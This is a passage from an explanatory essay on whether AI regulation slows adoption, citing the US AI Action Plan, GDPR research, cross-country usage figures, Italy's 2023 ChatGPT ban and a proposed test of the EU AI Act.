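The White House also cites adoption in arguing for lighter rules. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and proposes removing regulations that get in the way. It attributes slow uptake in fields like healthcare partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The plan therefore accepts part of the European argument, since regulators can provide clear standards.

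Rules can reduce the number of products. Vance used Europe's privacy law as his example, and there is evidence to support him. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimate that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. Many of the lost apps had few users, and some may have misused people's data, but a few of the apps that nobody built might have become popular. Privacy rules have delayed AI products too. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU only in March 2025, after a dispute with the Irish regulator about training AI on Europeans' posts.

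Even so, countries with stricter rules don't consistently use AI less. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that about 44% of working-age people in France and 42% in Spain used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. The United Arab Emirates, which has encouraged AI and regulates it lightly, came first with 64%. Microsoft based these estimates on adjusted usage data from its own products, so small differences mean little, but the gap between France and the United States is large.

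Differences within Europe are larger still. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both. Income, skills and the kinds of business in each country must explain most of that gap. These figures are weak evidence about the Act's effects, because most of its requirements didn't yet apply in 2025. Later that year, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

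A ban in Italy shows how quickly users can adapt to a rule. At the end of March 2023, the country's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose in Italy. Many Italians evidently still wanted ChatGPT even though the regulator had told them it broke the law.

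Researchers could test the AI Act's effect on adoption more directly, because the Act treats similar products differently. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while software that writes advertisements mostly doesn't. If the rules build trust and increase use, European companies' adoption of hiring software should speed up relative to advertising software once the requirements apply, with no matching change in the United States. If compliance costs matter more, European adoption of hiring software should fall behind.
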